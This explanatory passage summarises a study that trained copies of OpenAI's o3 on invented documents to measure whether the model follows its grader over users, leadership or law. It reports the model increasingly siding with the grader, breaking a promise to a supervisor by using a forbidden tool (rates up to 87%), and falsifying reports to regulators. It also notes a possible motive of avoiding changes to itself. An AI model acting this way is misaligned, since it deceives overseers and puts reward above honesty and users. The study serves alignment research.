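In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences or its users'. Models often recognise a direct statement of what the grader wants as a test, so the researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then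 compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks to determine whose preference the model followed.

The grader and users must have opposing preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks and began to use them might have inferred that users liked them too. In other versions, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of the leadership of OpenAI, which had developed the model, or with an invented European law.

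The researchers tested four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Its choices among those three changed much less.

They then tried a more serious conflict. To complete a coding task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

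| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model looks more honest than the other model in the right-hand column but much less honest in the left. Its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. These results come from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also warn that training on the documents could have changed the model in unintended ways. But a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

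The study does not show why a model follows the grader, because different motives would produce the same results. Højmark and colleagues note that the model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

The study tests whose wishes a model follows, which is closer to what Ngo calls obedience than to caring about anyone. A model could do everything its users asked and be indifferent to how they fared, and one that cared about them might sometimes refuse. For example, if a man who has gambled away his rent asks for help borrowing more money to win it back, an obedient model helps him find a lender. A model that cares about him may try to talk him out of it, even if it believes that the grader rewards doing as he asks. The documents in the study contain no such conflict between a user's wishes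 and wellbeing, because the preferences they describe are about details such as quotation marks, which don't affect how anyone's life goes.
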